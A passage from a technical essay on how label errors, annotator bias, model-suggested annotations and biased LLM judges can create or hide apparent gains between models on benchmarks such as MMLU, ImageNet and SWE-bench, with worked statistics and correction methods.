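| C's labels | 63% | 57% | 66% |

Each classifier did best on labels from the person whose labels it was trained on. On average, the classifiers scored 68% on that person's labels and 57% on the others'. If a benchmark had used C's labels as gold, the classifier trained on C's labels would have beaten the one trained on A's by 14 points. If the benchmark had used A's labels instead, the classifier trained on C's would have lost by six points.

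These differences may be somewhat overstated because each annotator's test set contained different remarks and a different mix of categories. The leftover category "other" made up 26% of C's test labels but 9% of A's, which could reflect the meetings they worked on as well as their habits.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) examined the same problem in datasets for language understanding, including the widely used MNLI and CommonsenseQA. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that annotators can disagree systematically because of their biases and values, especially about emotion, aggression and hate speech, and that a majority vote discards these differences. The gold labels then reflect the most common outlook in the pool. More recent experiments have examined the habit of accepting a language model's suggestions, which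 annotators can pick up as they work.

### How projects raise agreement without better labels

Several ordinary practices raise agreement whether or not they make the labels more accurate:

- Annotators discuss difficult items before anyone computes agreement. If the more confident person is wrong, the error becomes a shared one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of an Italian language model, reports agreement from before discussion instead.
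- The guidelines replace a hard question with an easy one, such as whether the main words of a claim appear in the passage.
- One person trains all the annotators. If the trainer thinks that "may cause" supports a claim that something "causes" an illness, everyone will label such passages the same way.
- The project drops the hard items. In Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, a radiologist and two trainees judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis. Their kappa was 0.381 on all 50 images and 0.517 on the 27 that remained after they had set aside the unclear ones. Baltay and colleagues warn that the higher figure doesn't describe the readers' overall reliability.
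- The project combines labels before comparing them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models' agreement with people rose by 0.08 in alpha, on average, when a majority vote replaced the individual human labels. It adds that the vote may override a reasonable minority reading.
- Every annotator sees the same suggestion from a model.

Some of these practices can also improve labels. Training and clearer guidelines often remove real confusion, and a discussion may end with the right answer. Kappa can rise whether or not the labels improve, so a rise isn't evidence that they did.

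### When annotators see a model's suggestion

Showing annotators a model's suggestions is the most serious of these practices when comparing models, because the shared errors may come from one of the models being compared. Suppose the old and new models are equally accurate, and both annotators see the new model's answer before choosing their own. On 30 passages, both accept a wrong suggestion. The new model gets credit for all 30, while the old model gets credit for only 10 because it gave the true answer on the other 20. By the equation above, the new model appears to be ahead by 40 items, or 4.0 points, when the true gain is zero.

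In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, and some of them saw suggestions from a language model. For each of 200 excerpts from New York, five people chose from 20 labels. Workers without help unanimously chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted those suggestions in advance. GPT-4's average F1 against the majority labels was 0.47 when workers had no help and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when workers had seen its own suggestions.

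An F1 increase of 0.32 with no change in the model is far larger than most reported benchmark gains. The increase may not all be error, since themes are open to interpretation and a suggestion may remind people of a label they had missed. But the suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts that mentioned basing vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

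The effects were smaller in two other studies. In *iSight* (Leiby, Yao and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists assessed stained tissue images before and after seeing the model's answer. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 volunteers marked events in surveillance videos, half of which came with AI suggestions. That study measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

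| Experiment | Agreement without and with suggestions | Match with reference labels without and with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Leiby and colleagues, images from the Human Protein Atlas | Kappa 0.63, then 0.70 | Location 68%, then 70%; intensity 57%, then 60%; quantity 52%, then 56% |
| Leiby and colleagues, images from Stanford | Kappa 0.74, then 0.76 | No reference labels |
| Gutiérrez and colleagues, videos | 0.62, then 0.67 | 0.63, then 0.64 |

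Leiby and colleagues take their results as a sign that the model improves pathologists' work. It may, but it had trained on millions of images with labels from the same atlas. A pathologist who followed it would move closer to the atlas's labels even where they were wrong, and the Stanford images had no reference labels to settle the question. In the video study, volunteers agreed more with each other, but their agreement with the consensus hardly changed. That consensus included the labels under evaluation, so it isn't an independent check, and Gutiérrez and colleagues describe the study as a pilot. Volunteers accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, so people can actively edit suggestions and still agree more with each other.

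Measuring annotators' errors directly requires items with known answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules. At that rate, two people checking the same figure independently would both accept an error of this last kind 48% of the time, and this would count as agreement. They would both accept a misspelled number only 3% of the time.

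The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so the figure for rule-based errors may be low partly because the rules were hard. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when several annotators see the same suggestions. The simplest precaution is to have annotators label test items without suggestions and keep models that will compete on the benchmark out of the labelling.

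### Checks that can expose a shared error

Annotators sometimes agree on a wrong label, so a check has to include items that nobody disputed. Independent experts could relabel a random sample without seeing the old labels or the models' answers. In the worked example, they would find about 10 wrong labels in a sample of 200. If they found none in a sample of 240, we could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.25%. At an error rate that low, the worst-case bound implies that the gain on the benchmark's own items is real.

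Baltay and colleagues had 51 school students judge the 50 knee X-rays with and without a classifier's help. The classifier had trained on labels from the same public repository as the images. Measured against the repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help (p = 0.002). On the 27 images that the three independent readers could classify, accuracy against the readers' labels rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% (p = 0.18).

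The smaller gain came mainly from leaving out the unclear images, since the repository's labels also gave no significant gain on the remaining 27 (p = 0.09). But when Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images, the gain was still not significant, whether they counted the unclear ones as healthy (p = 0.84) or as arthritic (p = 0.27). The readers' low kappa means their labels aren't clearly better than the repository's, but the original conclusion did depend on whose labels the researchers used.

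Relabeling with a different annotator pool is a cheaper check, and Jha found that even unanimous pairs from two pools can contradict each other. The check helps only if the new pool doesn't have the same reason to make the mistake. If the error comes from the guidelines, new annotators who follow them will repeat it, so at least some should get the question without the guidelines.

Items with known answers are best when the builders suspect a particular mistake. They could take 20 passages that clearly support a claim, insert a "not" in each, and mix them in with the ordinary items. Suppose both annotators miss the negation in 8 of the 20, and 120 passages in the benchmark contain a similar one. That suggests about 48 shared errors, though with only 20 planted items the 95% interval runs from about 23 to 77.

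The researcher also needs to measure how often each model matches labels known to be wrong, because these checks don't show which model benefits from them. On a yes/no item, a model matches a wrong label only by being wrong itself, so if it hasn't learned the annotators' mistakes, its match rate should be close to its usual error rate on passages of similar difficulty. Both models in the worked example are wrong on about 13% of the correctly labelled passages. The old model matches 20% of the wrong labels, which is unremarkable, but the new model matches 70%, far above its error rate.

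Baltay and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their classifier. It matched the repository's label on 17 of the 28 images that the readers had graded differently (61%) and on 18 of the other 22 (82%), so it was not especially likely to match the disputed labels. However, they had chosen the images to include a set number of the classifier's errors in each direction, so the result may not hold for its errors in general.

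A random sample often contains too few wrong labels to compare two models. If experts found 10 wrong labels in 200 passages, the new model would match about seven of them and the old model about two. Even if the new model's seven included both of the old model's, the exact p-value for the difference would still be 0.06. Re-checking only the passages where the two models disagree is more efficient. Another option is to run both models on a few hundred passages with an inserted "not". The builders already know the answers for these passages, so no annotator has to label them.

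## Why label errors gather where strong models differ

Starting the re-check with the 145 discordant passages makes sense because it saves work and because they probably have a higher share of wrong labels than the rest of the benchmark. That gap tends to widen as models improve.

Suppose again that 45 of the discordant passages are among the 100 on which the annotators disagreed. The annotators then agreed on 94% of the passages where the two models gave the same answer, but on only 69% of those where the models differed. If yes and no are equally common in both groups, kappa is 0.87 in the first group and 0.38 in the second. The overall kappa of 0.8 mostly reflects the first group, which has no effect on the gain.

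If the annotators are equally good, the first one is wrong on about half of those 45 passages. In that case, at least 15% of the labels that decide the gain are wrong, compared with about 5% across the whole benchmark.

### How the sound items drop out

As models improve, label errors make up a larger share of their misses, even if the errors are random. Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes/no labels are wrong at random. A model that gives the true answer 80% of the time misses 190 of the 950 correctly labelled items. It is also marked wrong on 40 of the 50 mislabelled items, because it answers those 40 correctly. Label errors therefore account for 17% of its misses. A model that gives the true answer 99% of the time misses only nine or ten correctly labelled items but is marked wrong on nearly all the mislabelled ones, so label errors account for 84% of its misses.

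This doesn't yet explain why errors would gather among discordant items. Whether two models give different answers to a yes/no item doesn't depend on its label, so random errors affect 5% of the discordant items however good the models are. Errors gather there when the same items confuse both people and models. Suppose that annotators guess on a hard fifth of the items, that both models guess on them too, and that the models err independently on the easy items. The two models will then differ on about 100 of the 200 hard items at every level of skill, while their differences on the easy items disappear as they improve:

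| Each model's true accuracy (second column: all items; third column: easy items) | Share of one model's misses that are label errors, if 5% of labels are wrong at random | Share of discordant items with guessed labels, if 20% of items are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 28% |
| 90% | 32% | 41% |
| 95% | 50% | 57% |
| 99% | 84% | 86% |

Real models share many of their mistakes and may do better than guessing on the hard items, so the last column is only a rough guide.

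A small gain can also come from a large number of discordant items. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that language models with similar accuracy still disagree on many questions in two reasoning benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

### Images that every classifier misses

The clearest measurement of this selection effect comes from ImageNet, because people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on them. According to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 28% for the images that one standard classifier missed and 61% for the 1,892 images that all 66 missed.

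Guo relates these quantities with a short formula. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *f* the share of all images that every classifier misses, and *c* the share of the mislabelled images that every classifier misses, then the share of wrong labels among the missed images is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

With π at 11.1%, *f* at 3.8% and θ at 61%, *c* is about 21%. About a fifth of the mislabelled images were missed by all 66 classifiers, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images that every classifier missed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what someone looking for hard images would want.

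The two relabellings agree on only 86% of images about whether the label is right, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the pattern doesn't depend on which one Guo used. By the older relabelling, 15.7% of all images have wrong labels, compared with 69% of the images that every classifier missed.

This matters for any benchmark whose builders deliberately keep the items that current models fail. One such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, takes half of its images from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of the ones with a usable relabelling had no correct label among the accepted answers. But ImageNet-A, whose builders also selected images that a model had failed, had wrong labels on about 10% of a sample, no more than ImageNet itself. Its builders had people pick out clear pictures of single objects after the screening, which may explain the difference. (That 10% comes from one annotator, who could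 not decide on 60 of the 200 images.)

Correcting the labels changed scores more than rankings. Guo rescored 103 models on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard in two ways. The first method added the correct answers but kept the old ones, so models kept all the points they had earned by matching wrong labels. The best model's accuracy rose by 8.0 points. The second method accepted only objects that the relabellers had found in the picture. The best model gained 1.0 point under this stricter scoring, because it also lost credit for 13% of the answers originally marked correct, and models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

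### Errors in answer keys

Multiple-choice exams have an answer key instead of annotators' votes, but the key can be wrong too. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. They also showed that a few percent more wrong labels could reverse the ranking of two models.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) examined the answer keys of MMLU. Students had collected the benchmark's questions from freely available online sources. Some errors were copying mistakes, such as a key of C where the source had B, and some questions lacked the context needed to answer them. The project, known as MMLU-Redux, estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors.

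In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance used models' shared answers to look for more label errors. As EconoTimes reported in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. In one case, the answer key was that importing a Chinese-made entertainment system lowers both US net exports and GDP, while all 12 models answered that GDP stays the same.

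Unanimous opposition from models is thus a strong sign that a key is wrong, but it finds only some of the wrong keys. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and all 12 models opposed the key on only 34 of them. The other 51 are a bigger concern when comparing two of these models. A wrong key that every model contradicts lowers every score equally, but on these 51 some models may have earned a point that others lost.

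Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, checked items of both kinds. They ran 12 models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks and had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys of three groups of questions:

| Questions | Number audited | Flagged | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer defensible, or question ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all 12 models | 107 | 65 (61%) | 19 | 46 |
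| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) | 6 | 54 |
| Solved by all 12 models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flags are most common among questions that no model solved, as with the ImageNet photographs. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that those 107 questions can't change the ranking. The ranking depends on the 445 questions on which the leading models disagree, and about one in eight of those has a doubtful answer key. Most of these doubtful cases are ambiguous rather than plainly wrong, which fits the idea that unclear questions account for the differences between strong models.

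Removing all 125 flagged questions broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the 12 models unchanged. That is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but less so about two models with close scores, since the gap between them can shrink a lot without changing sign. The audit also relied on a language model, and no clinician confirmed its verdicts. That model may share mistakes with the 12 models, which would make it unlikely to flag a wrong answer in the key that all of them also gave. Finding no errors in 60 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

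*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, used human reviewers instead. After 21 models had been tested, the reviewers re-examined the 20 questions that the fewest models had solved and 20 that every model had solved. They decided that two of these 40 questions should be removed and 19 revised, and all 21 questions were left out of the scoring. The reviewers came from the laboratories that wrote the questions and may have known who wrote each one, so they might have been more lenient than outsiders.

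### Items that weak models pass and strong models fail

If weaker models match the key on some item and stronger ones increasingly don't, the key is probably at fault. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They used a formula from educational testing for the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key:

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

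Here *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and *c* is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing. The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1, so *d* is the probability that an extremely strong model matches the key. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the fit with *d* = 0 is better, matching the key becomes less likely as ability grows, and the item is worth checking.

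Land and Bikel applied the test to 114 models and almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels. Simply ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%. However, they identified wrong labels by having GPT-5.4 weigh several strong models' assessments, so both percentages partly measure agreement among strong models.

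Errors of this kind favour the weaker model and hide part of a real gain, but wrong labels can also create a false gain. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to score answers by how much people would prefer them) that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that its developers had trained it on overlapping data or tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. A developer who replaced one of the similar models with this one would see a gain on every additional wrong label it matched.

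### When the label is a test verdict

Coding benchmarks typically label a model's answer by running tests on it. In SWE-bench, a model receives a description of a problem in an open-source program and edits the code to fix it. Hidden tests then determine whether the edit passes. Some come from the original human fix and check that the problem is solved, while others check that existing features still work. The test result serves as the gold label, and it is wrong if the tests reject a working fix or accept a broken one. Rerunning the tests usually gives the same result, so the labels are very reliable, but they may not be valid.

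OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks by having 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It discarded a task if even one reviewer reported a severe problem, which eliminated 68.3% of them, and kept 500 of the rest. This rule guaranteed perfect agreement on the 500 tasks, because all three reviewers had to find each one free of severe problems.

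Eighteen months later, OpenAI looked again at the tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. There were 138 of these, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible. That is 82 tasks:

- In 49, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed.
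- In 26, the tests covered extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other seven had various other problems.

At least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) were therefore faulty. The true number may be higher, because nobody re-examined the other 362, and tasks whose tests accept bad fixes would tend to be among those that o3 solved.

Over the preceding six months, the top score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of about 30 tasks. OpenAI concluded that such improvements no longer reflect meaningful progress in real software development. The audit makes that plausible but doesn't establish it. Even if the earlier leader had passed none of the faulty tasks, it would have failed at least 43 tasks with no known fault, which leaves room for a gain of 30. On the other hand, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.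 Scoring the old and new leaders on the 418 tasks with no known fault would help show whether the gain reflects real progress.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286, and their verdicts put the number at 249 (34.1%). The two results aren't fully independent, since the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

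The best model had passed 587 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks (80.3%), but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks. Even if the model passed all 482, it must also have passed at least 105 broken ones.

Some tests are so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, which still leaves at least 36 broken tasks to explain. A model might guess the unstated detail that a strict test requires, perhaps from conventions elsewhere in the code. The engineers may also have been too harsh on some tests. And models may have seen the original fixes during training, which can create false gains even where the tests are sound. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce some of the fixes or problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified.

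So a model can score above the share of sound tasks, and a score below that share doesn't prove that the model solved only sound tasks. When comparing two models, which model passed the broken tasks matters more than how many broken tasks there are.

### Relabelling the discordant items blind

The most useful check on a gain is to have new people label the items that decide it. For the worked example, the procedure would be:

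1. Take all 145 passages on which exactly one model matched the gold label.
2. Mix in perhaps 60 passages on which the models agreed, so that the relabellers don't know which ones are in dispute.
3. Hide the gold labels and the models' answers, and shuffle the passages.
4. Have at least two qualified people label each passage independently, with "unclear" as an option.
5. Overturn a gold label only if the relabellers agree against it, then score both models again and repeat the paired test.

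Suppose the relabellers overturn 12 of the 85 labels that favoured the new model and 6 of the 60 that favoured the old one. Each overturned label takes a point from one model and gives it to the other. The new model alone is now right on 85 − 12 + 6 = 79 passages and the old model alone on 60 − 6 + 12 = 66. The gain has fallen from 25 items to 13, and the paired test gives

$$z = \frac{79-66}{\sqrt{145}} \approx 1.1$$

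The p-value is about 0.28, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.1 to 3.7 points. The new model may still be better, but this benchmark no longer provides good evidence that it is.

If 5.3% of the gold labels were wrong at random and the relabellers made no mistakes, the relabellers would overturn about three of the 85 labels and five of the 60, and the gain would rise from 25 items to about 28. A fall in the gain instead suggests that the original labels favoured the new model, although with only 18 overturned labels the fall could also be due to chance.

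The relabellers' own mistakes are another possible explanation. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), a committee of three AI models answered questions about images without seeing the stored labels or the answers of the model under study. In a sample of 100 of that model's apparent failures, the researchers had found that 45 were real mistakes, where the label was correct, and 37 came from wrong labels. The committee rejected 35 of the 37 wrong labels, but it also rejected 12 of the 45 correct ones.

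Relabellers who wrongly overturned correct labels at that rate would reduce the gain in the worked example from 25 items to about 12, even if every gold label were right. They would also overturn about 39 labels instead of 18, and a similar share of the labels on the 60 extra passages where the models agreed. A high rate on those passages would suggest that the relabellers are careless or are reading the question differently. Requiring two people to agree before overturning a label removes most independent mistakes.

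If the relabellers find a passage unclear, the simplest treatment is to drop it for both models and report how many passages each group lost. This will probably happen often, since 39 of the 60 flagged questions on which the leading models disagreed in the medical audit were ambiguous.

Other kinds of benchmark require two changes. When items have more than two answer options, both models can miss an item with different answers, and a corrected label may match one of them, so the relabellers should get every item on which the models' answers differ, including those both missed. For coding tasks, reviewers should read both models' edits and judge whether each one solves the problem as described, without knowing which model wrote it or whether it passed the tests.

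### Why both models' failures need checking

Developers naturally look at what their own model got wrong. If they find faulty labels there and correct them, the result can be badly biased, even when every correction is right. The same 18 overturned labels would give very different results depending on where someone looked:

| Discordant passages re-checked | New model alone right | Old model alone right | Gain | p-value |
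|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 60 | 2.5 points | 0.04 |
| Only the 60 that the new model missed | 91 | 54 | 3.7 points | 0.002 |
| Only the 85 that the old model missed | 73 | 72 | 0.1 points | 0.93 |
| All 145 | 79 | 66 | 1.3 points | 0.28 |

Checking a model's failures can only raise its score, because it misses the wrong labels that the model matched. If the new model's developers checked only its failures, they would report a larger and apparently much more certain gain, while a defender of the old model who checked only that model's failures could report that the gain had vanished. The audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same problem because it began from o3's failures. It is good evidence that many tasks are faulty, but removing only those tasks would favour o3 in a comparison with another model.

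*The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch puzzles in which one word must fit three clues, ran into this problem. It first reviewed the wrong answers of only a few models and found some that also fitted all the clues. Crediting these would have been unfair to the other models. The experiments had produced 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to read, so the paper also reviewed every wrong answer that had occurred at least six times, added the good ones to the key and rescored every system.

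This is a sensible compromise, though it still favours the models they reviewed in full. A correct but unusual answer from one of those models earns a point, while an equally good one from another model stays marked wrong unless enough systems gave it. A comparison of only two models usually has few enough discordant items to check them all.

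## When a language model does the grading

Checking discordant items by hand is practical when answers are short and labels are fixed. Many benchmarks instead require essays, summaries or long conversations, and people can't grade thousands of those for every new model. Developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. To justify this, they compare the judge's grades with human labels on a sample of answers. If agreement is high, they let the judge grade new models without further human checks.

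A gold label is fixed before any model answers the item, so it is the same for every model. A judge model grades each answer anew, so its mistakes can depend on which model wrote the answer. High agreement on older models' answers therefore doesn't show that the judge will grade a new model's answers the same way.

### How well judges agree with people

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 language models from nine providers as judges on three sets of paired answers. In MT-Bench, experts picked the better answer or called a tie. JudgeBench labels answers by objective correctness, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The judges gave about 541,000 verdicts, including repeat runs and runs with the answer order swapped.

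| Benchmark | Pairs | Raw agreement, worst to best judge | Kappa, worst to best judge | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

A judge's rank depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The material being judged matters just as much. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences on only 68% of comparisons from a public chatbot arena.

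The best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three roughly balanced outcomes. Their figures don't fit this explanation. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that the two numbers imply:

$$P_e = \frac{P_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa} = \frac{0.849-0.511}{1-0.511} \approx 0.69$$

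If chance agreement had been one third, kappa would have been 0.77. For chance agreement to reach 0.69, the judge and the experts would both have to favor the same outcome, each choosing it about 82% of the time, which is far from an even split among the three outcomes.

A likelier explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The raw agreement leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. A judge that picks a winner in those pairs loses kappa but no raw agreement. If chance agreement really is one third, a kappa of 0.51 means that the judge matched the experts on about 67% of all comparisons. It would get that result if a fifth of the pairs were ties and it missed all of them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the same judge's kappa is 0.90, close to the 0.91 that its raw agreement of 95.6% would give with a chance agreement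 of one half. (Its JudgeBench figures imply a chance agreement of 0.77, so the two measures may differ in some other way too.)

The missing ties matter for judging a gain because two models of similar quality will often produce equally good answers. A judge's agreement on clear winners is weak evidence of how it handles ties.

### A false gain from a judge with a high kappa

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 hard questions with free-text answers. The old and new models each answer 400 correctly. A judge passes 95% of the correct answers from either model. It also passes 4% of the old model's wrong answers and 8% of the new model's.

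| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge passes | 380 of 400 | 380 of 400 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 24 of 600 | 48 of 600 |
| **Score** | **40.4%** | **42.8%** |

The judge grades 94.4% of the answers correctly, and its kappa with a perfect human grader would be 0.88, yet its grades show a gain of 2.4 points between two equally good models. Adding more questions would make this false gain look more certain, because the error bars would shrink around 2.4 points instead of the true difference, zero.

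The general formula shows when this is a serious problem. Let *θ* be the share of a model's answers that are correct, $q_1$ the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it fails. The model's expected score is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

If both models have the same $q_1$ and $q_0$, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by $q_1+q_0-1$. A poor judge then shrinks the gain, as random label errors do, but doesn't create one. If the judge wrongly passes one model's answers more often than the other's, and $q_1$ is the same for both, two equally good models appear to differ by the gap between their wrong-pass rates times the share of wrong answers. With both models at 84% accuracy, the same wrong-pass rates of 4% and 8% would produce a false gain of only 0.6 points. Hard benchmarks are more exposed to this error because models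 give more wrong answers on them.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that some reported improvements may come from judgment errors of this sort. Fiedler (2026) found an example in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using questions from MMLU-Pro, where the true answers are known. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were within 0.3 points of each other on the maths questions, but when Mistral Large graded their answers, its raw verdicts put the slightly weaker model 4.6 points ahead.

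### What can make a judge favour one model

Length used to be the main suspected source of bias, since early judges tended to prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this preference on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used a single prompt and warn against generalising.

Other features of presentation still affect verdicts. Zhao and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed citations. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Adding only source labels produced much of the effect, and extra length alone didn't explain it. A new model that lists its sources could therefore show a benchmark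 gain without giving better answers.

Telling judges to ignore citations removed this preference, but the stricter instructions also led them to call ties where people had found one answer clearly better. A benchmark that used those instructions could miss a real gain.

The order of the answers is another source of bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study by Norman and colleagues, with an alpha of 0.992 between repeated runs on MT-Bench. It also favoured one position, choosing the answer there about 69% of the time. If a developer always put the new model's answers in that position, the new model would beat an equally good rival by a wide margin. Jha found that three other judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items when the answers swapped places.

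Running each comparison in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie removes most of the advantage an answer gets from its position. It doesn't remove the effect of the verdict's format, which can be larger. When Jha changed only whether a judge replied with a structured record or a bare digit, the judge gave the same verdict in both formats on just 47.2% of 500 items.

The choice of judge also affects the score. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess the same GPT-4o-mini answers. On requests such as financial advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers as unsafe, unlike the other judges. A developer who changed judges between testing the old model and the new one could therefore produce a large apparent safety gain even if the two models were identical.

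It's harder to say how much a judge favours its own model family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites 2024 research in which judges preferred their own output. Fiedler's data include a judge grading a model from its own family, but they don't show a simple preference. Gemma 4 31B was much worse at telling right biology answers from wrong ones when they came from Gemma 3 than when they came from Qwen, scoring 0.18 and 0.53 on a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. But Mistral Large, which belongs to neither family, showed nearly the same gap (0.09 and 0.38), so something about Gemma 3's answers probably made them hard to grade.

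### Measuring the judge's errors for each model

The first remedy is to have people grade a sample of each model's answers, then compare the judge's grades with theirs separately for each model. The judge's two error rates summarize this comparison better than kappa because they show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. In the example above, kappa would be a reassuring 0.91 for the old model and 0.86 for the new one, even though the judge's leniency or strictness would remain hidden.

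Fiedler recommends reporting $J = q_1+q_0-1$ for each model, the same scale on which Gemma 3 scored 0.18. A difference in $J$ between the models is a warning, but equal values don't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose a judge passes 95% of one model's correct answers and fails 92% of its wrong ones, but passes 92% of another model's correct answers and fails 95% of its wrong ones. $J$ is 0.87 for both. If each model is right 40% of the time, the judge still puts the first model 3 points ahead.

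The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose the judge passes 4% of one model's wrong answers and 8% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, people would have to grade about 550 wrong answers from each model, and each model in the example has only 600. With 100 wrong answers from each, the judge would pass about four from one model and eight from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

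### Correcting the score

If the error rates are known, the formula for the expected score can be solved for the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen introduced for medical screening in 1978:

1. People grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded.
2. Among the answers that people found correct, the share that the judge passed estimates $q_1$. Among the wrong ones, the share that it failed estimates $q_0$.
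3. The judge's score *p* on the whole benchmark is then converted into an estimate of the true accuracy:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the example, the old model's corrected score is (0.404 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.95 − 1) = 40%. The new model's corrected score is (0.428 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.95 − 1) = 40%, so the correction removes the false gain.

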